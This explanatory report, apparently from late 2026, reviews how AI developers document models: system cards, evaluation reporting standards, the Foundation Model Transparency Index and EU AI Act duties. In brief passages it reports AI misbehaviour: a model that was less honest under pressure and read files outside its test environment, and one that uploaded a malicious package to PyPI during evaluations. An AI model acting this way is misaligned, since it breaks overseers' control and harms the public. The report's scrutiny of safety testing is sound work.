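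Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that only big companies had read it. The administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. An exempt developer that wanted to run the same tests voluntarily and publish the results would not know what the tests were.

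There are reasonable arguments for exempting open models. In August, they were less capable than the best American hosted models, and the administration didn't want to burden the industry while it competed with China. Many leading open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to hand unreleased models to the US government. The EU similarly exempts open models from some of its documentation duties, unless they are among the riskiest.

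The argument from capability has weakened quickly. By November, anyone could download a model that AISI found about as good at hacking as a leading hosted model from June, two months before the White House finished the framework. The argument about Chinese developers doesn't apply to Ergo, because Amazon could show that model to the government as easily as OpenAI shows the government a hosted one.

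Testing before release also matters more for open models than for hosted ones, because nobody can take back the weights once they are released. A developer can arrange this testing without a government framework, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

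## System cards: safety tests and red-teaming as reported by the leading laboratories

The companies with the most capable models test them before release and report many of the results in system cards. They began doing this voluntarily, but California law now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

### From two pages to more than 300

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed was one or two pages long. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 had about 60 pages, and Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 had about 120. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, had 319 pages, and the September card for their successors had 212.

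Cards have grown longer partly because models can do more. The smile detector in the original model card proposal could not break into a company network or help design a virus, so it did not need to be tested for those abilities. Companies have also adopted policies that require specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, and they use the cards to explain whether a new model has crossed one.

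For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards with their supporting pages and counted about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading each.

### Releases without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later. A Google product director told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. The first version of the card was six pages long. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said it was not a frontier model.

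OpenAI and Google each chose the label that excused it from publishing. OpenAI's reason is better, because a model that is no more capable than its tested predecessors probably adds little danger, but readers had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 was no more capable. Google's reason is weak, because calling a model "experimental" doesn't protect the people already using it.

Other companies started later. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

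### What the September 2026 cards contain

Anthropic and OpenAI published major system cards two days apart in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable is for the public, and Mythos has looser safeguards for approved biologists and security specialists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 28,000 words, according to *Model Cards*, an online index from Free Systems, the newsletter that Campsie and colleagues write for.

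| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Less than 1 page | About 1 page |
| Weapons, hacking and automated AI research | 45 pages, including an update on alignment risk | A chapter starting on page 71 |
| Harmful requests, child safety and mental health | 11 pages | About 7 pages |
| Hijacking of agents by planted instructions | 9 pages | 2 pages |
| Bias, political even-handedness and elections | 7 pages | No heading in the first nine chapters |
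| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 49 pages | About 23 pages |
| Whether people can monitor the model's reasoning | Part of the alignment chapter | About 28 pages |
| The model's own welfare | 27 pages | No heading in the first nine chapters |

Bias is no longer as central as it was in the original model card. Only three pages of Anthropic's 212-page system card cover the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about groups of people. About two more compare performance across languages.

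Security coverage is also uneven. Anthropic gives 14 pages to hacking ability and the safeguards around it, but covers the protection of the weights against theft mainly as one item in a list of safeguards.

Anthropic names the broad sources of its training data (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) and describes how its web crawler behaves, but it lists no datasets. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar complaint about the June models, listing their size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed despite the lengthy card. These cards cover safety broadly but give little detail on provenance, which is roughly the reverse of the Model Openness Framework. A hosted model with private weights would get no class under that framework, however good its safety report.

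Red-teaming results often take the form of expert opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rate how much it helped, from 0 (no more than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With so few chemists, an average would hide this disagreement, but Anthropic plots each expert's rating as a separate dot.

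OpenAI and Anthropic both published new system cards in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses dangerous capabilities near the front, whereas the September card didn't reach them until chapter 10. Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of most major system cards, found no meaningful changes in Anthropic's account of training (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

In November 2025, Google published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on dangerous capabilities, so the length of the card alone understates how much Google discloses. Free Systems indexes two newer Google cards, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with nine cards from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. The index is selective, so these counts don't show that Google documents fewer of its models.

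### Reading one result: an RNA design test

One test in Anthropic's September card shows how much a reader needs to know to interpret a result. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment. Without being told what the experiment measured, the model has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as highly as possible. Anthropic treats this skill as an early warning because people could use it to enhance a virus or design a toxin, though they would need many other skills too.

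Dyno grades the predictions by rank correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order matches the true one. A perfect match gives 1 and random guessing gives about 0. If *n* is the number of sequences, *d* is the gap between a sequence's predicted and true rank, and there are no ties, the correlation is:

1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

Suppose a model ranks five sequences correctly except that it swaps two neighbours. Each of the two is one place out, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

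| What a reader needs | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final version of Mythos 5.1 |
| Safeguards | Looser than in the public version |
| Effort | Eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens (short pieces of text) |
| Human baseline | 57 people with skills in machine learning and biology, asked to spend at most two to three hours |
| Thresholds | The average attempt beats the 75th percentile of the people, or beats the best person |
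| Result | The model passed the lower threshold on both tasks, and one attempt at prediction beat the best person |
| Results left out | The chart omits attempts that scored below the median person |

This is a good report by current standards, but the card is clearer about the version used for this test than about those used for others. It states on page 15 that every evaluation in the chapter used the final version, but explains on page 17 that several results came from an earlier version with its training against harmful requests removed. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards in another.

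Tests of how dangerous a model is should be run with safeguards off, since attackers may get around them. But customers want to know how the product performs with safeguards on, which is how the results in the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* were measured unless it notes otherwise.

The time-limited test probably understates what the model can do. In a second version, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. Readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra time and how much from the examples.

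The human comparison dataset is unusually large, but Dyno has been collecting it since 2018, and early participants lacked today's software. The card also calls the participants "candidates", so some may have been applying for jobs. The missing dots on the chart are less worrying than they look, because hiding weak attempts makes the model seem more dangerous, which is against the company's interest here.

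The biggest gap in system cards is in explaining how test scores affect a lab's decisions. Anthropic assessed whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, its threshold for a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The model passed the lower threshold on the RNA test, but Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2, mainly because red-teamers found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor. The card doesn't give an RNA score that would have changed this conclusion.

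### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a six-part checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It builds on an earlier checklist by one of its authors, revised with reviewers who knew about transparency standards, test design or weapons risks.

| Group | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability the test measures, its link to a real threat, and an example question |
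| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, how experts wrote and checked them, and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The model version, the safeguards, and the tools and effort used to get the best performance |
| Model performance | Typical results, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group was, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded and what evidence would have changed its mind |

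A grader gives each item 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The RNA test would probably score well on the baseline and effort, but worse on interpretation.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another. All three were weak on providing example questions and describing the test conditions. The reports came out before STREAM, so the gaps are a baseline for measuring progress and don't show that the companies ignored the standard.

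STREAM mainly grades how well a company describes a test, so a thorough account of a poor test can score well. That account should at least let an expert see that the test is poor.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope, covering evaluations of every kind, and fills in most of the record automatically. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and sorted the recommendations into five stages: designing the test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it afterwards, and publishing the results. They accept partly filled cards because they think compulsory forms put developers off.

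Each score on an Evaluation Card has a full address. "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several tests, so the card gives the family of benchmarks, the collection that published the score, the exact benchmark, the part of it and the scoring rule. The card then gives readers four signals:

- whether it includes the settings needed to repeat the test
- how complete the documentation is
- who reported the score, and any known risks of relying on the benchmark
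- whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

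The audit also found that where developers and outside testers had reported on the same thing, developers gave none of the basic settings and outside testers gave 16.6%. The figure for developers may understate what they disclosed, because the platform draws on existing databases and can miss a setting that appears on page 25 of a system card. The lack of second opinions is a more robust finding, and a better reporting form would do little to fix it.

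### Selective and incomparable results

The system cards include unflattering results, even though every developer decides which results to publish and critics reasonably suspect developers of leaving such results out. Anthropic, which ran most of its September tests itself, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and that it exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

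Developers can also be selective by not running a test. Anthropic skipped a set of older tests of AI research ability because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It disclosed this and gave a sensible reason, but when a developer doesn't disclose a skipped test, readers can't tell that it is missing. A standard could require developers to list every test they planned and explain why they dropped any of them.

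Comparing companies is harder still. Campsie and colleagues found that laboratories run different tests, and that when they run the same one they often use different versions, tools or levels of effort. Even a single company's results can shift. When Anthropic updated its software for a virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.221 either way, so the update did not change the conclusion about danger, but ranking models by such small gaps would be misleading.

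The choice of statistic also affects how risky a model appears. Heron's developer could report the 11 successes in 400 malware attempts as a success rate of 2.75%, or as about a 75% chance that an attacker who tries 50 times will succeed at least once (1 − 0.9725⁵⁰, if the attempts are independent). A standard that specified the statistic would prevent companies from choosing the one that suits them.

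### Dangerous detail and excessive length

Publishing a working jailbreak or a recipe for evading biological safeguards would help attackers. But companies can safely publish most of what a reader needs to interpret the RNA test, such as the number of attempts, the time limit and the human baseline. They can redact the dangerous details and give the full version to a regulator.

When a company redacts a report, readers can't tell whether it removed a passage to protect the public or itself. Anthropic's August risk report included measures of how much AI speeds up the company's own research, but the public version omits many of them as sensitive. An independent reader with access to the full text could confirm that the reasons for the omissions are good.

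Length causes a different problem, because even an honest company can bury an important result in a 212-page document. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that one cause is the amount of material that has to be included in case something goes wrong, but that looks exactly as one would expect.

Long cards also contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and the next day removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model. Readers can see the correction in the card's change log. Keeping such a log takes little effort, and any standard could require it.

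Anthropic and OpenAI now publish summaries of their system cards. Anthropic's is four pages long and includes bad news. OpenAI published a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra alongside the full card, calling the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the full card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Someone who reads only the summary could easily miss such a caveat, so a summary should include the main limits of the evidence along with the main results.

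### What a good result proves

A long list of passed tests can give people too much confidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of incidents in which Claude models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity evaluations while disregarding evidence that they were on the real internet. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier system cards but considered these incidents more serious, which means the cards had understated how severe the behaviour could be.

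Reviewers can also dispute a laboratory's judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes", since the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a line that the data don't define. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good and agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have met that threshold.

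In one exercise reported in the September card, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario, but concluded that the model can't replace scarce experts. Both claims may be right, because the task was narrower than developing a weapon. Readers can question Anthropic's conclusion only because it published the exercise, which is a strong argument for broad documentation, even of tests that prove little.

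### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version, with its separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with all their public safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of defence.

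SecureBio could test the model it received, but testing a model reveals little about what the company knows or how it makes decisions. Two recent arrangements go beyond model testing.

In September Anthropic described an initial eight-week agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which the two could agree to extend. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

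OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

The right to publish matters most, because an assessor who finds a problem and can't report it is of little use to anyone outside the company. In early November, for example, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold for this risk includes AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. When the company decided days later that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's figure. The estimate is too uncertain to settle the argument, since its range runs from just below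 the threshold to well above it, but it gave both sides a figure to argue from that didn't come from Anthropic.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Examiners have legal powers to enter a bank and demand records, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it. A company that dislikes an assessor's findings could decline to renew the agreement, and the assessor knows this. An agreed scope may also leave out the subject that most needs attention. These weaknesses would be smaller if companies published the full terms of access, announced any refusal to renew and let assessors disclose unmet requests.

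## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: openness and safety in one score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks. Readers can use the scores to compare rival companies, which they can't do with even a detailed assessment from inside one company. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. Openness, provenance, safety tests, security, the cost of training and the number of users all count towards the score.

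### A hundred questions worth one point each

The score is the sum of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

| Heading | Indicator | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open weights | "Are the model's weights openly released?" |
| Openness | Terms of use | "Are the terms of use of the model disclosed?" |
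| Provenance | Model dependencies | "Is the model(s) the model is derived from disclosed?" |
| Provenance | Public datasets | Which five public sources supplied the most data? |
| Risk | Risks evaluation | Did the developer test for risks before release and publish the results at release? |
| Security | Model theft prevention | How does the developer protect the weights from theft or leaks? |
| Security | Misuse incidents | "Are misuse incidents involving the model disclosed?" |

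Most of these questions concern disclosure, even when the subject is openness. All 13 companies got the point for terms of use, for example, because a company earns it by publishing its licence, however restrictive. Bias has no indicator of its own in this edition, though a company can include it among the risks it evaluates. None of the security questions covers signatures or hashes.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote their own reports, answering every question. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers wrote the reports from public documents, with an AI agent helping to search. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

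The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives the reason for each scoring decision. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on web pages and e-books, and had licensed some data. DeepSeek got no point for data acquisition methods, partly because readers couldn't tell whether it had collected the e-books itself or taken them from an existing dataset. It did get a point for its sources of synthetic data (data generated by models), because its papers explain which models it used.

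A company can also earn a point by stating that it has nothing to disclose. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM got the point for its sources of user data by saying that it doesn't train its models on customers' prompts. This is reasonable, because customers learn something useful. The rule on data workers' pay and conditions is harder to defend, because a company can get the point by saying it doesn't know what they are.

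### More silence about data than about risk

The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Wan and colleagues give average scores for 15 topics, which together cover 89 of the 100 indicators.

| Topic | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties (such as size and languages) | 5 | 15% |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% |
| Computing power | 9 | 26% |
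| Impact | 7 | 29% |
| Data acquisition | 12 | 31% |
| Risks | 5 | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 37% |
| Model information | 4 | 38% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 40% |
| Model access | 4 | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% |
| Policy on model behaviour | 4 | 67% |
| Release | 8 | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 69% |
| Safeguards for products and outside developers | 5 | 75% |

Companies disclose least about the contents of their training data. They score slightly higher, and about equally, on where they got the data and on risks. IBM got full marks on all three topics, and without it the averages fall to 8% for data properties, 25% for data acquisition and 27% for risks. The high scores at the bottom of the table are mostly for policies and instructions, which companies write for customers anyway and seldom reveal anything a rival could use.

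Some companies refuse to discuss their training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. One reason Google gives is that attackers could use details of its sources to plant harmful material in the training data.

IBM scored on all 34 indicators about inputs, so full disclosure of inputs is possible. However, IBM estimates that it spent $10 million on a model with 8 billion parameters. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by showing competitors how it built the model, so IBM's example is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google than it seems.

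### Evaluations that outsiders can't repeat

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1 would not count as published at release because it appeared eight months after the weights. A good capability score attracts customers, but Wan and colleagues think a bad risk result could expose a company to lawsuits.

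The published risk results also lack much of what a reader would need to check them:

- Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation.
- Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.
- Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work, and none released enough to let others repeat those tests.

The reproducibility result partly reflects a strict rule under which a company doesn't earn the point if it shares dangerous prompts with a vetted tester but not the public.

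No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it used to measure capabilities. A model may have memorised answers that appeared in its training data. Suppose a model takes a test of 500 questions, 200 of which were in its training data. It answers all 200 correctly, and 200 of the other 300. Its developer can truthfully report a score of 80%, but the model got only 67% of the unfamiliar questions right. The same problem can affect safety tests, since a model that has seen a well-known set of harmful requests may refuse those and comply with new ones.

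Eight companies explained how they protect their model weights, while only four published risk results. The topic scores imply that the eight included IBM and AI21 Labs, even though anyone can download the weights of the models the index scored for those two companies. Both may still need to protect unreleased models, but a buyer of the scored models learns little from their explanations.

### Open weights and wider disclosure

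The five developers with open-weight models averaged 50 points, and the eight with private weights averaged 35. Two of the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, account for the higher average. They averaged 81, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the index's researchers, therefore warns against assuming that a company that opens its weights will be transparent about its practices.

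DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were among the most influential of 2025, scored slightly below the average for companies that released no weights. Each scored 75% on basic information about the model, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI scored 0%. However, that topic includes the model's size and architecture, which people can largely work out from the downloaded files. On risks, DeepSeek and Meta scored 20% and Alibaba scored 0%.

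Some of the questions are easier to answer for hosted models, because a developer can count the users of its own app but not the people who run a downloaded copy. This doesn't explain much of the gap, because DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all run their own services too, and IBM got 80% on usage data with an open model. The researchers wrote the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may have lowered those companies' scores, but Meta wrote its own report and still scored only 31.

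A company's score seems to depend more on who its customers are than on whether it releases its weights. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the three highest scorers, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. Business customers often want to know about training data and risks before they build on a model, because they may be liable for what it does. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the index covers only 13 companies and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored 39.

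### Two rankings from the same index

The topic scores can be used to test roughly how much a ranking depends on which topics it covers. Data acquisition, data properties, model information and model access together have 25 indicators, mostly about openness and provenance. Risks, safeguards in the model and monitoring after release have 17, mostly about risk and security. A company's points in each topic are its percentage score multiplied by the number of indicators in that topic.

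| Company | Weights | Total (of 100) | Openness and provenance (of 25) | Risk and security (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 25 | 16 |
| Writer | Private | 72 | 14 | 10 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 16 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Private | 46 | 6 | 11 |
| Google | Private | 41 | 6 | 6 |
| Amazon | Private | 39 | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Private | 35 | 1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 10 | 3 |
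| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | Private | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| Midjourney | Private | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Private | 14 | 0 | 0 |

IBM comes first in both rankings, but the order of the seven companies from Anthropic to Alibaba almost reverses. Meta leads the seven on openness and provenance, followed by DeepSeek and Alibaba, then Anthropic and Google, then Amazon, with OpenAI last. OpenAI leads them on risk and security, followed by Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among all 13 companies, OpenAI rises from a tie for tenth on openness and provenance to second on risk and security.

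The grouping is crude. For example, model access includes free credits for researchers, and the training code indicator belongs to a topic with no published score. But the result doesn't depend on the exact choice of risk topics. Adding the five indicators on safeguards for products and outside developers leaves the seven companies in the same order, except that DeepSeek and Alibaba tie.

A standard with a narrow scope would therefore make Meta look much better documented than OpenAI, and a standard about risk alone would do the opposite. The index gives Meta 31 and OpenAI 35, which suggests that they are about equally well documented.

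### Adding unlike disclosures together

OpenAI and DeepSeek also have similar totals, 35 and 32, but they got the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI got 25 points that DeepSeek missed, DeepSeek got 22 that OpenAI missed, and they had only 10 points in common. Someone deciding which company to trust with a particular job needs to know which points each one got.

Weighting every indicator equally also gives some subjects far more influence than others. There are 20 indicators on training data and five on risks, so a company that discloses nothing about its data loses four times as many points as one that discloses nothing about risks. Publishing the weights of a leading model earns one point, and so does publishing a chart of the staff who built it. Few people would consider these equally valuable, but they would disagree about how to weight them.

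Different weights might not change the ranking much. If each of the 15 topics counts equally, however many indicators it has, Amazon passes Google, Meta passes DeepSeek, and xAI moves just ahead of Midjourney. The other companies keep their places. The main problem with a total score is that one kind of disclosure can make up for another. A company with no risk evaluation can recover the lost point by describing its plans for future models. The classes of the Model Openness Framework don't allow this, because no other component can make up for a missing required one.

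Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that different readers need different information, and the same applies to scores. A lawyer worried about copyright could use the data scores, and a hospital could use the scores for risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues publish all of these scores, which are more useful than the total. The total mainly helps people who want to put pressure on companies, since a single ranking is easy to report and embarrasses the companies at the bottom.

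### What the score rewards

The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean a model is safe. Heron's developer would get the same point for reporting 11 successful malware attempts in 400 as for reporting 390. IBM reported scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better, but the index awards the point whether or not those scores are good enough. The results Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, whereas the index scored IBM for Granite 3.3.

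Rankings of safety practice can differ greatly from rankings of transparency. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which relied on a panel of experts, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the top three. In the transparency index, Anthropic came fourth, Google fifth and OpenAI seventh. The two rankings are compatible because a company can put serious work into safety and still keep its data sources secret.

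Scores also depend heavily on the effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Some of this gap probably existed before the reports were written. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as released weights or a change log. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio for the full score is about 2.2, so much of the difference seems to come from writing the report.

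This makes the index a weaker measure of how open companies usually are, but a better tool for getting information out of them. The reports are public and often contain facts that appear nowhere else. The researchers also gave companies a model answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format. Other documentation standards could easily include model answers to help developers like those at IBM who filled in FactSheets and struggled to guess what readers would need.

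The researchers have industry ties. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has partnerships with IBM and Google, and one of the researchers joined Google after the team had finalised the scores. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the partnerships didn't affect the results. Readers can check the scoring for themselves, since the reason for each of IBM's 95 points is available to read.

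### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The first two figures are fairly comparable, since *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, although companies had started to write their own reports. For 2025 the researchers replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators, and 55 were new.

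Many of the changes made points harder to get. In earlier editions a company could score by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Four of the companies were new, and all four scored below average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74%. The 17-point drop therefore reflects changes in the questions, the companies and how the researchers collected answers, as well as any real decline.

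Some companies did disclose less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and the energy it had used. Neither disclosed this in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, partly because the researchers scored a hosted model instead of an open-weight one. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, although IBM and Writer improved greatly under the stricter rules. Wan and colleagues give examples of the decline on the unchanged indicators but no average, so readers can't tell how large it was.

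No 2026 edition had apparently been published by early December 2026. The scores are for models that their developers have since replaced, such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, and xAI's score of 14 dates from before it began publishing extensive documentation. Wan and colleagues expect the data scores to rise in the next edition, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

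## The EU rules for general-purpose models: more documents for higher risk

Summarizing training data is one of four duties the EU's AI Act gives companies offering general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers and report the results to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most of the documents the Act requires go to regulators or business customers, not to the public.

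### Duties in each tier

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the current law, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces, every developer of such a model must:

- write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to regulators on request
- inform downstream developers, who build the model into products of their own
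- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public.

Some models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their developers have four more duties, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, part of a website from the Future of Life Institute. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods and document their red-teaming
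- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to highly capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

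Applying this definition to a new model takes judgement, so the Act also sets a measurable threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can change this threshold, as its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of the model's number of users, scalability or access to tools.

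### The Model Documentation Form

The Act's annexes list what the documents must cover but don't provide a format. Most large developers use the format in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary. Companies that sign it can show they comply with the Act by following it, and other companies must show compliance another way.

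*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a form for both the technical documentation and the information for downstream developers. The form marks who should get each answer, and some readers get a less precise version than others.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
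| Base model, if any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distribution channels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
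| Other released items, such as data or code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools, hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
| Training process, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data and broad sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
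| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
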